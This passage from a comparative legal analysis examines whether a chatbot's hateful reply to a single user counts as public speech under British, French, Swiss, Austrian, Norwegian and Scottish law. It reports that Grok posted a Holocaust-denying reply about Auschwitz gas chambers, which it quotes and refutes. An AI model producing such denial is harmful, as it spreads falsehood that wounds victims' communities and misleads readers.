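- It does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers.
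- It cannot generate pornographic content.

Many closed loops meet these conditions, but the Act does not exempt replies simply because they are private. Two chatbots could each give one user the same racist answer, and the Act might cover only the chatbot that searches the web. A chatbot that falls within the Act solely because it can generate pornography must keep children away from that content, but this duty does not cover racist text. If a user posts a reply on social media, as in Variant D, the platform must treat it like any other user's post.

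*Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, calls the gap a "legal loophole". Parliament gave the government a way to close it in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, allowing the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. The regulations must aim to reduce the risk of harm from "illegal AI-generated content", or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The Online Safety Act imposes stricter duties for these offences, which include stirring up hatred.

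Regulations could give chatbot providers, including foreign services with links to the United Kingdom, duties similar to those of social media and search companies. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. Ministers could use this unusually broad power to rewrite almost any provision of the Online Safety Act, and Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports criticism of its breadth.

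The government does not appear to have made any regulations under the power yet. It must report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, unless it presents draft regulations before then. Until regulations take effect, a chatbot that meets Ofcom's three conditions remains outside the Online Safety Act.

### When AI-generated content is illegal

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines "illegal AI-generated content" as AI-generated content that is "illegal content" under section 59 of the Online Safety Act. Under that section, words or images are illegal content if using, possessing, viewing, publishing or disseminating them amounts to a relevant offence.

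This works well for child abuse images, because possessing them is a crime even if nobody else sees them, but less well for hateful text. Reading such text alone is not an offence, and neither is keeping it without a plan to show or spread it. In Variant A, the provider has probably not published the passage to the public either. On a literal reading, the passage would not be illegal content, and the first part of the new power would not cover a private reply like this.

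A court could instead ask whether publishing the passage would be an offence. That reading suits a law meant to prevent harm, since a provider has to design its safeguards before it knows who will read a reply or what they will do with it. But it would also classify much lawful private text as illegal content, because people can lawfully write many things to a friend that would be criminal on a placard. Section 59 refers to conduct that amounts to an offence, which fits the literal reading better.

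The Online Safety Act already has a special rule for the mental element of content produced by bots. Hall notes that the relevant state of mind is that of the person "assumed to control the bot". This rule helps when a machine has no intention of its own, but it does not resolve the lack of an audience.

Ministers could try to solve the problem in the regulations, because section 216A lets them change definitions in the Online Safety Act. They could make a chatbot's text count as illegal if publishing it would be an offence. A provider might challenge such a rule by arguing that the power is meant for content that is already illegal.

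The part of the power that covers facilitating priority offences offers a safer legal basis. A chatbot that writes racist leaflets for a march can facilitate an offence even though only one user sees the reply. Regulations could therefore require providers to reduce that risk by preventing such replies, whether or not the replies count as public. In practice, the same safeguards would also stop many replies that users meant to keep to themselves.

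### The disputed chatbot offence

Law firms disagree about whether the 2026 Act also created a criminal offence for chatbots. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act made it an offence to develop or make available a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, and Wiggin says much the same. But on 11 June, six weeks after the Act became law, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described the offence as a proposal and said AI developers faced no immediate risk. RPC traces the proposal to amendments that the House of Lords approved on 18 March.

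RPC is probably right. Sections 248 and 249 of the Act deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they contain only the power to make regulations and the duty to report on progress, not an offence. A Lords amendment becomes law only if the House of Commons agrees to it. The other two firms most likely described the bill as the Lords had amended it, not the Act that Parliament passed.

As RPC describes it, the Lords' offence would have depended on what a chatbot produced, so a provider might have been liable for content that only one user saw. By contrast, a power to make regulations creates no such liability until ministers use it.

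According to a government factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Like Hall's proposal, the offence concerns what the model is for, not how many people see its output. But making a realistic child abuse image is already a crime, even in private, so the new offence targets a tool for committing an existing one. An equivalent offence for hatred would go further, because reading hateful text in private is not a crime.

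## France: public and non-public offences, and Grok's replies about Auschwitz

In France, hateful speech can be an offence even when it is not public, but the penalty is then only a fine. A provider that convinces a French court its replies are private may therefore still face a lesser charge. Holocaust denial is an exception, because French law punishes it only when it is public. Paris prosecutors are investigating that offence over a reply on Elon Musk's social media platform X by Grok, the chatbot built by his company xAI.

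### The two tiers

The Press Act of 29 July 1881 punishes public speech. Article 23 lists the means that make speech public: words spoken in public places or meetings, writings and images sold, distributed or exhibited, posters in public view, and any electronic communication to the public. The articles on incitement, insult and Holocaust denial all refer to that list. If the speaker used none of those means, the Penal Code may still punish the speech as a *contravention*, the lowest class of offence in French law.

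| Statement | Maximum penalty if public | Maximum penalty if not public |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to racial hatred | One year in prison and €45,000 | €1,500 |
| Racial insult or defamation | One year in prison and €45,000 | €1,500 |
| Holocaust denial | One year in prison and €45,000 | No offence |

The maximum fine for the non-public offences doubles to €3,000 for a repeat offender. Article 24 bis, the denial offence, applies only to a person who uses one of the means in Article 23. The Conseil constitutionnel (2016), France's constitutional court, upheld Article 24 bis after a convicted Holocaust denier challenged it.

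A man who tells a friend over dinner that the gas chambers never existed therefore does not commit the denial offence. A prosecutor might try to charge him with non-public incitement instead, because the Conseil constitutionnel reasoned that denying Nazi crimes is in itself an incitement to racism and antisemitism. But the Conseil was justifying an offence that Parliament had limited to public speech, and French judges must interpret criminal offences strictly. If he added that Jews had invented the story for money, a charge of non-public racial defamation would be more plausible.

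Some members of parliament have tried to close this gap. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, would have made non-public denial a *délit* (a mid-level offence) and let courts order 20 to 120 hours of community service. It does not appear to have become law.

### Closed groups and the community of interests

When someone addresses a group, French courts ask whether a "community of interests" links the recipients, meaning a shared membership or purpose close enough that the speaker is not addressing outsiders. A circular to a union's members about union business normally stays within such a community, but it can become public if the writer also sends it to people outside the union.

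The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, applied this test to social media on 10 April 2013. An employee had posted remarks on Facebook and MSN about exterminating female bosses like her own. Only a very few people, all approved by her, could see them. The court agreed that these people formed a community of interests, so the insults were not public. But it partly overturned the appeal court's judgment because that court had not considered whether the remarks were non-public insults. In 2018 the Cour de cassation's employment chamber likewise treated posts in a closed Facebook group of 14 people as a private conversation.

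People who do not restrict their audience get less protection. In another employment case in 2011, the Besançon court of appeal treated comments on a friend's Facebook wall as public. It considered that anyone who wants to keep such remarks confidential must use the network's privacy settings.

The test can have the uncomfortable result that messages within a small neo-Nazi chat group count as non-public, because the members closely share a purpose. The non-public offences reduce this problem. For example, the Frankfurt police officers, whose messages German courts did not regard as distribution, might at least have been fined in France.

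### Letters and private correspondence

A letter to one person is not public, and if it attacks somebody other than the recipient, even the non-public offences may not apply. The Cour de cassation has held that defamatory remarks about a third person in a personal letter are punishable as non-public defamation only if the writer sent the letter in conditions that ruled out confidentiality. If an activist sends the same letter to hundreds of unrelated households, a court can treat the mailing as public distribution because no community of interests links the recipients.

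For electronic messages, a 2004 statute on the digital economy defines communication to the public as making content available to the public, or to a category of the public, unless the content has the character of private correspondence. The statute does not define private correspondence, but a government circular of 17 February 1988 describes it as a message meant exclusively for one or more identified people. By contrast, a public message goes to an undifferentiated audience, and its content does not depend on who the recipients are.

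The 2004 statute also defines online communication to the public as the transmission of digital data "on individual request", by a process that allows sender and receiver to exchange information, again excluding private correspondence. The definition was meant for services such as websites, but it describes a chatbot rather well. To defend itself, a provider therefore has to show that the reply was private correspondence, not merely that one user asked for it.

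### What Grok wrote

On 17 November 2025, Grok posted a reply in French on X about the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau. According to The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, a user had asked it to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. Grok claimed that the chambers had been "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and that their ventilation suited this purpose rather than mass executions. Holocaust deniers have made this claim for decades. In fact, the Nazis murdered more than a million people at the camp, most of them Jews, and used Zyklon B to kill people in the gas chambers.

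The reply was still visible on Wednesday evening and had been viewed a million times, according to the AFP report *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, and the anti-racism organisation SOS Racisme announced criminal complaints for denying crimes against humanity, according to Keystone-ATS's *France*. French ministers also reported the content as "manifestly illicit", according to The Independent's *Grok investigated over ‘Holocaust denial content’*, which mentions racial defamation as another possible offence.

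In later posts, Grok acknowledged that the reply was wrong and said it had been deleted, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. A correction may reduce the harm, but it does not undo the publication.

### The investigation

Prosecutors already had an open investigation into X. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, traces it to two complaints in January 2025 about changes to the platform's algorithm, one of them from the member of parliament Eric Bothorel. In July, the Paris prosecutor's office (2025) asked the gendarmerie to investigate X and the people who ran it for tampering with a data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from it, both as part of an organised group.

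On 19 November the prosecutors added Grok's remarks to that investigation and said they would examine how the AI works, Keystone-ATS reported. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed suspected offences that included denial of crimes against humanity and others concerning child abuse images and sexual deepfakes. LDH (2026) welcomed the search. X called the allegations baseless, Hendrix reports, and Musk called the search a "political attack".

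Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Neither attended. On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The office asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI, under formal investigation. This status makes someone a suspect, but it is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if they do not answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

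The judges do not appear to have announced a decision on that request. In early September, AFP's *Face à l'explosion de la criminalité en ligne, une "cybercombattante" au tribunal* (2026) mentioned that the head of the cybercrime section had asked for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, but reported no decision. So no French court has yet ruled on whether anyone is criminally responsible for Grok's reply.

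### Who could be convicted

The prosecutors describe the denial count as "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok", without specifying who made the denial. News reports have called it complicity, but in May the Paris prosecutor's office used that word only for the child abuse images. Complicity would require a main offender, and it is not obvious who that would be. The user who asked for a comment did not write the denial, and Grok cannot be prosecuted.

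The companies may also have a defence to this count. Article 43-1 of the 1881 Act exempts companies from liability for press offences covered by the Act's own rules on responsibility, and a 1982 statute on audiovisual communication has a similar exemption for electronic publications. The 1982 statute instead places responsibility first on the publication director, provided the message was fixed before it reached the public. Otherwise, responsibility falls on the author or, if there is none, on the producer of the service.

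These rules could help a prosecutor because they allow a court to convict someone who did not write the words. But it is unclear whether a reply that software generates and posts without human review was "fixed" beforehand. The Conseil constitutionnel also limited the producer's liability in 2011, ruling that the creator of a discussion site is not liable merely because of a user's message whose content he did not know before it went online. Musk's lawyers could ask for the same protection, although Grok's reply came from the company's own system, not from a member of the public.

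Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the reply, so it is hard to see how this count could apply to her.

### Variant E: a reply in a public thread

In variant E, the reply was clearly public because Grok posted it in a thread that anyone could open. It was therefore a communication to the public by electronic means from the moment it appeared. The million views are evidence of harm, but the offence does not depend on them. The result would be the same in Hall's more general scenario B.

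The public thread also weakens the argument that a chatbot is only the user's writing tool. A person who drafts a pamphlet with software can read the text privately and decide whether to publish it. On X, Grok published its answer to the user's question under its own name before the user could read it.

Suppose the same user had asked the same question in Grok's private chat window and received the same answer. The claim about typhus would have been just as false and offensive, but if the reply were private correspondence, the denial offence, which can carry a year in prison, would not apply. There is no lesser offence for non-public denial, so no denial offence would be committed unless the user shared a link to the conversation or otherwise passed the answer on.

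### Variant A: a private reply to one user

The test passage could be both incitement and racial insult. Unlike Grok's claim about typhus, it could therefore fall within either tier.

A prosecutor seeking the heavier penalty would argue that the provider offers its service to everyone and sends each reply on individual request, just as a website sends its pages. The prosecutor would add that the reply is not private correspondence, because the provider does not know who the user is and replies regardless. The user would therefore belong to what the 1988 circular calls an undifferentiated audience.

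The provider has the better argument. Unlike a website, the chatbot responds to the user's words and sends the reply only to her account. When a company answers a customer's complaint by email, the email is private correspondence, even though the company would answer any other customer too. Whether software writes the email should matter little, since customers reasonably expect automated messages about their bank accounts to be private.

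The Paris prosecutor's office is also investigating a suspected violation of the secrecy of electronic correspondence, as a separate count in the Grok investigation. It has not said which messages are involved. If they include conversations with Grok, prosecutors would find it awkward to argue in another case that a chatbot's private reply is not correspondence.

Variant A therefore probably falls outside the 1881 Act, though this is a prediction about how French courts would apply the old distinction between public and non-public offences to a chatbot.

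It is less clear whether the reply amounts to a non-public offence. The provider would rely on the rule about confidential letters, because the reply attacks people outside the conversation and a private chat can be confidential. This is a good defence to non-public insult, since members of the group can hardly be insulted by something they never hear about.

Confidentiality is less convincing as a defence to non-public incitement than to non-public defamation. A confidential letter does little damage to an absent person's reputation, which is a good reason not to punish it as defamation. Incitement does harm by persuading the recipient, and confidentiality does not prevent that. The wording of the offence does not require more than one recipient, so a French court could fine somebody for a reply that only one user read. This would be difficult in Germany or England.

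Such cases are still hard to discover unless the user complains, because of the rules on the secrecy of correspondence. The provider could also argue that it supplied a text the user in the test exchange had asked for, and did not urge her to do anything. That argument would be weaker if she had asked an ordinary question.

Unlike the press offences, the non-public offences can apply to companies, for which the maximum fine is five times that for individuals. A first offence could therefore cost the provider up to €7,500. French law does not ordinarily require proof of intent for a *contravention*, although a judge may well doubt that incitement to hatred can be unintentional.

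### Variant B: many users who ask separately

In Variant B, no community of interests links the provider's users, who are strangers and have in common only that each has an account. A prosecutor could compare the provider to the activist who posts the same letter to hundreds of households.

The community of interests test was made for one message with several recipients. A court can use it to decide whether those recipients are outsiders to one another, but not to decide when separate messages become a single publication. If each reply is private correspondence, a court would need a further reason to call a thousand of them public.

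As in Canada and Germany, an extremist group that instructed its chatbot to spread hatred would have a much weaker case that the replies were non-public. Its message would depend little on who was asking, so a court following the 1988 circular could reasonably call it public. Whether the message is public matters particularly for denial, because prosecutors would have no non-public offence to use instead.

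The number of replies could matter for an ordinary provider because French courts add together the fines for separate *contraventions*. If a court accepted that each reply was non-public incitement, a company could in theory be fined €7.5 million for a thousand replies, without the prosecutor having to prove that any of them was public. A prosecutor would probably not bring so many charges, and judges would probably not accept them all where no employee had read the replies. Still, French prosecutors could use separate charges to deal with repeated replies without treating a thousand private conversations as one public speech.

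## Switzerland, Austria and Norway: personal ties or number of recipients

A chatbot reply with one reader could be public in Switzerland, at least on a literal reading of the leading case, because Swiss courts consider the personal ties between the people involved rather than their number. Austrian and Norwegian courts look for an audience of at least 20 or 30 people, so one reader is too few. It is less clear whether a prosecutor in those countries may count together 30 people who each received a separate reply. No court in the three countries appears to have ruled on a chatbot's private reply.

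### The lecture in the forest hut

On 26 September 1999, 40 to 50 skinheads attended a lecture on the origins of the SS and the Waffen-SS in a remote forest hut. The organiser had sent written invitations to members of his group and some acquaintances, and the lecturer had invited a few people he knew. Nobody got in without an invitation. Prosecutors in Bern charged the organiser and the lecturer under Article 261bis of the Swiss Criminal Code, which punishes people who publicly incite racial hatred, spread racist ideologies or deny genocide.

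Two cantonal courts regarded the meeting as a closed event and therefore acquitted the men. The guests shared beliefs, the organiser had picked them, and there was no sign that the lecturer's remarks would spread beyond the meeting. The prosecutor replied that if shared beliefs made an audience private, a political party's conference could be private too.

In *6S.318/2003* (2004), reported as BGE 130 IV 111, the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) overturned the acquittals. The court reasoned that racist attacks on human dignity deserve punishment in themselves, but that Parliament did not want criminal investigations to reach into people's close private lives. Because the requirement that a remark be public only has to protect that private sphere, the court treated everything outside it as public. A remark is private if the speaker makes it among family or friends, or in another setting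 marked by personal ties or special trust.

The skinheads did not form such a circle. They came from several groups, not all of them knew each other, and some who did had no personal bond. Their common ideology and the check at the door could not make up for the missing personal ties, because Article 261bis is also meant to stop racist ideas from becoming entrenched among people already drawn to them. French courts might have reached the opposite result, because under their community of interests test a closely shared purpose can make a group private.

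The court convicted no one and sent the case back to the cantonal court to decide whether the lecture met the other elements of the offence.

### Letters, posted books and a bookseller

Until 2004 the Bundesgericht had asked whether a statement could reach an indefinite number of people, or a fairly large group without personal ties. In cases about written material, that usually meant counting recipients. The forest hut judgment lists the main results:

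| What the accused did | Public? |
|---|---|
| Sent an antisemitic letter to 432 people | Yes |
| Sent a letter to about 50 people | Yes |
| Posted a racist book to seven people he knew | No |
| Advertised a Holocaust denial book in his magazine but sold no copies | Yes |
| Kept fewer than ten copies of such a book out of customers' sight and sold it only on request | No |

Whether spoken remarks counted as public depended more on where they were made. On a sunny June evening, a man loudly abused someone on a residential street in front of six people. His remarks were public because any number of strangers could have walked past, although the six people alone would not have been enough.

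The fullest discussion of forwarding is in the Bundesgericht's *126 IV 176*. A man in Switzerland had posted a copy of a book to each of seven people in Germany, all of whom he described as fellow "revisionists". One published a magazine, and the Zurich court thought the sender should have expected him to spread the contents. The Bundesgericht disagreed, reasoning that nobody can control what even a close friend will repeat, so a high risk of forwarding does not make a message to a few people public. Somebody has to actually pass it on to a larger group. German law is stricter, because a sender who expects the material to spread to a circle he cannot control can be guilty even if nobody has passed it on.

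The 2004 judgment stopped relying on the number of recipients alone, but it did not expressly reject the point about forwarding. Sending material to seven recipients may now count as public, because the sender had only loose contact with at least four of them. The bookseller's acquittal is also doubtful, since the court mentioned it as another example of the purely numerical approach it was abandoning.

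Felber (2004), in *Öffentlich ist, was nicht strikt privat ist*, reported the change as a considerable extension of the offence. But the historian Georg Kreis (2004) complained of careless and even malicious misunderstandings, and thought that a regular gathering of colleagues would probably remain private. Switzerland's Federal Commission against Racism (EKR 2007) advised that a racist remark is public if the people who hear it have no personal bond with one another. Swiss courts have since applied this approach to closed Facebook and WhatsApp groups, so the Frankfurt police officers' chats might have counted as public in Switzerland unless the members were close.

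### One reader without a tie of trust

In Variant A, the user has no family or friendship tie with the provider. A prosecutor would say that there is no special trust between them either, because she just clicked to accept the terms of use and the company would have taken almost anyone as a user. If everything outside a circle of personal ties or special trust is public, the reply is public even though she is its only reader.

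Trust between a chatbot user and the provider runs mainly from the user to the company. The provider could point out that users tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and that it promises to keep their conversations confidential. But the speaker needs the exception here, and the provider has no particular reason to trust an account holder it has never met. A doctor and a patient also start as strangers, but their relationship carries duties of confidence that a general-purpose chatbot service does not ordinarily have.

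The provider's privacy policy would not settle the matter either. Wermelinger (2005), then the data protection commissioner of the canton of Lucerne, warned in *Was ist im Strafrecht öffentlich?* that such a narrow idea of privacy would be disastrous in data protection law, where it could leave only the closest family and friends protected. Wermelinger concluded that the meanings of "private" and "public" depend on the purpose of the rule in question. The same chat could therefore be personal data that the company must protect and still be public under Article 261bis.

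However, the best answer to the prosecutor is in the forest hut judgment itself. The Bundesgericht added that a conversation between only two people is private even if they do not know each other well, because speaking one-to-one creates confidentiality. Under this rule, the provider does not need an existing relationship with the user for the chatbot's reply to count as private.

The judges surely had two human beings in mind, and the prosecutor might object on that ground. As in Canada, though, that objection is hard to reconcile with a prosecution that treats the provider as the speaker. The purpose of the exception also weighs against the objection. Investigators would normally need the user's chat history to prove what the provider had told her, and Parliament wanted to keep them out of that kind of exchange.

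A Swiss court would therefore probably treat Variant A as private, though the 432 letters raise some doubt. Each letter presumably had one addressee, but no court would treat the mailing as 432 confidential conversations. Confidentiality evidently requires something like a conversation, not just a single reader for each copy. An ordinary chatbot meets that condition fairly well because the user can reply to it.

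The personal ties test also changes what the prosecutor has to prove in Variant B. The test sets no threshold number of recipients, so the prosecutor does not need to add the users together, and 30 private conversations do not become public merely because of their number. The number can still influence the decision. If an extremist group instructed a chatbot to give everybody the same message, a court could reasonably compare it to the circular letter, or to the recorded hate line in Canada, and find that the conversation was only a method of delivery. On that view, the first reply could be public even before a second user signed up.

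### Austria's ten and thirty

Austria's incitement offence, section 283 of the Criminal Code, requires the offender to act both publicly and in such a way that the statement "becomes accessible to many people", according to the text in JUSLINE's *§ 283 StGB Verhetzung*. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the statement becomes accessible to a broad public, for instance in print or by broadcast. Austrian lawyers commonly take "a broad public" to mean about 150 people.

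For the basic offence, the Supreme Court takes "public" to mean about ten people and "many people" to mean about 30, according to a summary of its case law, OGH (2025). In an April 2025 decision, the court repeated that 30 is a guide, not a fixed number. A statement must meet both conditions, so the higher figure usually decides the case. For example, a message to a chat group of 12 strangers may be public, but it is not accessible to many people.

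Variant A falls well short of the Section 283 threshold. The test is how many people could have had access to the passage, so the prosecutor need not find 30 who read it, but only one person can open the user's conversation. The user's relationship with the provider is irrelevant at this stage.

An older Austrian case matters more for Variant B. Between April and October 1979, a writer in Graz whom the judgment calls Lisbeth A mailed about 90 copies of an anti-Jewish book to people from her address book. The appeal court in Graz upheld her acquittal, partly because a larger group could not perceive the act directly. The OGH (1982) said the appeal court had confused directness with simultaneity. Each recipient could read the book directly, and it made no difference that they did so at different times and in different places. Her acquittal still stood because the prosecution had appealed to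 the OGH only to correct the law.

Lisbeth A's mailing was not confidential either. She had picked names from her address book more or less at random, and her ties to these friends and acquaintances were loose. The court contrasted them with relatives who hear something within the family. Austrian law therefore does not depend only on the number of recipients. Even an audience that reaches the guide figures can be private if the speaker meant the communication to be confidential.

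### Nazi revival and private messages

Austria has a much stricter law for Nazi propaganda. Section 3g of the Prohibition Act, the 1947 statute against reviving Nazism, punishes activity "in the National Socialist sense" that the Act's more specific offences do not cover. According to OGH (1978), such activity includes one-sided, favourable printed accounts of Nazi policies and aims. That case was about extracts from a book, but section 3g sets no minimum audience, and Austrian courts have since convicted people for sending Nazi pictures in private WhatsApp chats.

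Letters have also led to convictions under the Act. A foreword quoted in a judgment on JUSLINE describes one well-known example, an engineer who received three years in prison, one of them unsuspended, under section 3h, the Act's Holocaust denial offence. According to the foreword, he had merely sent letters to "opinion leaders" questioning details of history. The evidence is thin, because this is the foreword's description and not a court's finding. Section 3h also has its own publicity requirement, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen to somebody who wrote to one person.

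The passage in the test exchange attacks a group but does not necessarily praise Nazism. If the chatbot instead wrote a tribute to Hitler, the provider could not defend itself against a charge under section 3g by arguing that only one user saw it. It would have to argue that nobody at the company had intended or accepted Nazi activity. That would usually be true of an ordinary provider, but not of a neo-Nazi group that had set up the chatbot to recruit people, even if only one person had ever used it.

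### Norway's larger number of persons

Under section 185 of the Norwegian Penal Code, anyone who publicly makes a discriminatory or hateful statement can be fined or imprisoned for up to three years. The section covers gross negligence as well as intent, so a company that ignores complaints about its chatbot faces more risk under it than under the Austrian offence.

Under section 10 of Norway's Penal Code, an act is public if someone does it in the presence of a larger number of persons, or if people could easily observe it from a public place and did. Expressing a message is also a public act if the speaker does it in a way suited to reach a larger number of persons. The preparatory works, which Norwegian courts rely on heavily when interpreting statutes, put that number at roughly 20 to 30.

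The words "suited to reach" mean that the court looks at the method of delivery, so an open web page can be public before anybody visits it. In Variant A, the provider delivers the reply to one account, so the method is suited to reach one person. The prosecutor could argue that the service as a whole reaches far more than 30 people, but the test in section 10 applies to the message.

Section 185 also has a separate rule for non-public statements. A person who makes a hateful statement to someone it targets, in the presence of others, faces a fine or up to one year in prison. The rule protects people from humiliation in front of bystanders, and a few bystanders can be enough. It does not cover Variant A, because the user is alone. She also may not belong to the targeted group.

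The rule could matter for a chatbot that talks. If a Muslim family asks a voice assistant about housing and it answers with abuse of Muslims, the statement reaches its targets while others are listening, and there would not need to be 20 listeners. A court would still have to decide whether a company makes a statement "in the presence of others" when none of its staff is in the room.

### Adding up separate replies

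If courts count each reply in Variant B separately, the audience is always one and the provider is safe under these numerical tests, however many people use the service. If they add the users together, the approximate thresholds give these results:

| Users who receive a similar reply | Austria, section 283 | Norway, section 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too few | Too few |
| 12 | Public, but not accessible to many people | Probably too few |
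| 25 | Public, but probably not accessible to many people | Borderline |
| 30 | Roughly enough for both requirements | Probably enough |
| 150 | Probably a broad public, with a higher maximum sentence | Enough |

Lisbeth A's case shows that Austrian courts can count together people who received a text separately over six months. A chatbot provider therefore cannot rely on its users reading replies at different times. Swiss judges likewise treated the 432 letters as one mailing when they still used the number of recipients to decide whether a statement was public.

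But in both cases, the sender chose one text and decided to send it to many people. Unlike the people behind Canada's hate lines, an ordinary chatbot provider has done neither. If a help desk employee gave 30 callers similar racist answers over a year, people would call him a persistent racist, but they would not normally say he had made one statement to 30 people.

Adding up recipients across conversations would also hardly distinguish a careful chatbot company from a careless one, since any busy service would eventually pass the threshold. A hypothetical service that holds a million conversations a day and produces a hateful passage in one out of every 100,000 would produce ten such passages a day. The provider would reach Austria's lower figure on the first day and the higher one, 30, on the third. With safeguards ten times better, it would reach 30 after a month. It would also be hard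 to say when the offence took place, because the first 29 replies would presumably be lawful until a thirtieth user received one.

The mental element would prevent some of these results. In Austria, the provider must at least accept that the statement will become accessible to many people, and a company that works hard to prevent such replies can deny having accepted this. In Norway, gross negligence is enough, so the company's records of complaints and its response to them would matter more. Neither rule settles whether there has been one statement to many people.

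The better approach is to add together the recipients of separate replies only when the replies deliver essentially the same message and somebody has decided to offer that message to many people. An extremist group's chatbot would meet both conditions, and the 1982 decision would then be a strong precedent in Austria. A provider that stores one hateful answer and knowingly keeps serving it to everyone who asks would probably meet them too. In the ordinary form of Variant B, an Austrian or Norwegian court should probably treat the 30 recipients as separate audiences of one person each.

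## Scotland, Victoria and South Africa: offences without an audience requirement

In Scotland, a company that sends a racist passage to one user can commit a hate speech offence even if she reads it alone at home, because the offence requires a second person but not a public audience. The Australian state of Victoria introduced an offence in 2025 that appears to cover such a case too. South Africa has passed an Act that expressly covers communication with a single person, but it had not come into force by March 2026.

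Canada's ban on advocating genocide also makes no exception for private conversation, but it covers only the most extreme statements. The newer laws in Scotland, Victoria and South Africa cover hatred more generally, so a provider accused under one of them would need a defence other than the privacy of the chat.

### The Scottish offence

Section 4 of the *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021*, in force since 1 April 2024, applies to a person who "communicates to another person" material of the prohibited kind. The ways of communicating include "giving, sending, showing or playing" the material, or making it available to someone "in any other way". Because showing and sending both count, a Scottish prosecutor would not need to argue, as one in England might, that a company displays a typed reply rather than sends it.

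The offence has two versions. For racial hatred, the material must be something a reasonable person would consider threatening, abusive or insulting. The accused must also intend to stir up hatred, or a reasonable person must consider that result likely. For hatred based on religion, disability, sexual orientation, age, transgender identity or variations in sex characteristics, insulting material is not enough and the prosecution must always prove intention. The maximum sentence for both is seven years.

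A person can also commit either version by behaving in a threatening or abusive manner. This alternative does not mention a recipient, so in theory someone could commit the offence with nobody listening, though a prosecutor would struggle to prove that someone ranting alone meant to stir up hatred in anyone, or was likely to.

The Act has exceptions for internet companies, but they are a poor fit for chatbots. Under Schedule 1, a company that merely transmits or stores information is not liable if the information was "provided by a recipient of the service", which here means the user. The user provides the prompt, but the company's software writes the reply. The company could claim the exception for the reply only by arguing that the user is the reply's real author. If that were right, the company would hardly need the exception, because nobody would have communicated the reply to another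 person.

### The argument over private homes

Until 2024 the Public Order Act 1986 applied in Scotland too, including its exception for words that stay inside a dwelling. The Scottish government deliberately left that exception out of the new law. Its *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) list places where threatening or abusive behaviour could arise, including "at the dinner table or elsewhere in the home".

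Humza Yousaf, then the justice secretary, defended the omission before the parliament's Justice Committee. According to the transcript on the Scottish Parliament's *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Bill* page, he asked whether society is comfortable with a person stirring up hatred against Muslims at home when the same behaviour would be criminal on the street outside. He worried about the effect on children in the house. He also gave the example of a dinner party host who sets out to stir up hatred against Jews, and whose guests then commit offences against Jews.

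The committee's convener, Adam Tomkins, asked, "How can a person commit an offence against public order in private?" He pointed out that anything the guests did would itself be a crime. Yousaf answered that the host, who had intended the result, should also be culpable.

In February 2021, Liam Kerr, a Conservative member, proposed an exception for private dwellings. He called prosecuting people over a private conversation at home "a violation of privacy", according to *Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Bill* (McCallum, 2021), a briefing for members. The Herald reported that he also feared police would question children about what their parents had said at dinner. Yousaf replied that victims of hate crime would take no comfort from learning that the person who stirred up the hatred was immune because he did it in his own home.

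The committee rejected Kerr's amendment. It had already opposed an absolute defence for dwellings, though it also warned against prosecuting people for personal views expressed in a private space with "no public element". Lord Bracadale, the judge whose review led to the bill, advised members to think carefully before extending a public order offence into private life, according to the Christian Institute's *Scot Govt*. The institute is a campaign group that wanted to keep the exception. Parliament passed the bill by 82 votes to 32.

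Yousaf's dinner party example is a good reason not to exempt homes altogether, because a host who wants his guests to attack people is dangerous wherever he speaks. But the example depends on intention, which Yousaf stressed the prosecution would have to prove. The newer offences do require that proof, while the racial offence needs only a likelihood of stirring up hatred. His argument therefore does not justify applying the racial offence to someone who says something vile at home without meaning to persuade anybody, or to a provider that never wanted its chatbot to write the passage.

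Kerr's concern about witnesses applies differently to a chatbot, because the provider's servers and the user's phone may both hold the exact words, whereas a family argument normally leaves no record. Section 5 allows a sheriff to grant a warrant to search any premises where there are reasonable grounds to suspect that police will find evidence of a section 4 offence. Police investigating a provider could therefore search the home of a user who had committed no offence.

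### Charges under the Scottish Act

COPFS, Scotland's prosecution service, received reports of 67 charges of stirring up racial hatred under section 4 in 2025–26, up from 29 the year before. Charges concerning the other characteristics fell from 63 to 48. These figures cover charges, not convictions, and do not separate private messages from public speeches or posts.

One case that ended in convictions involved both private and public conduct. According to a sentencing statement from the Judiciary of Scotland (2026), a woman sent racist and antisemitic messages, voice notes, images and videos between December 2021 and June 2024, and distributed racially provocative leaflets in public places. The charge under section 4(1) covered only the last few months, after the Act came into force. She pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to decide whether a message to one person would have been enough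 without the leaflets.

Some commentators have warned that the Act could apply to material published abroad and read in Scotland. James Chalmers, a law professor, accepts this "up to a point", but notes that it is not new. In *The Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021*, he explains that Lord Bracadale recommended leaving the existing rules on jurisdiction unchanged. If a user in Edinburgh read a Californian company's reply, prosecutors would have a link to Scotland, but it might not be enough.

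### Victoria's incitement offence

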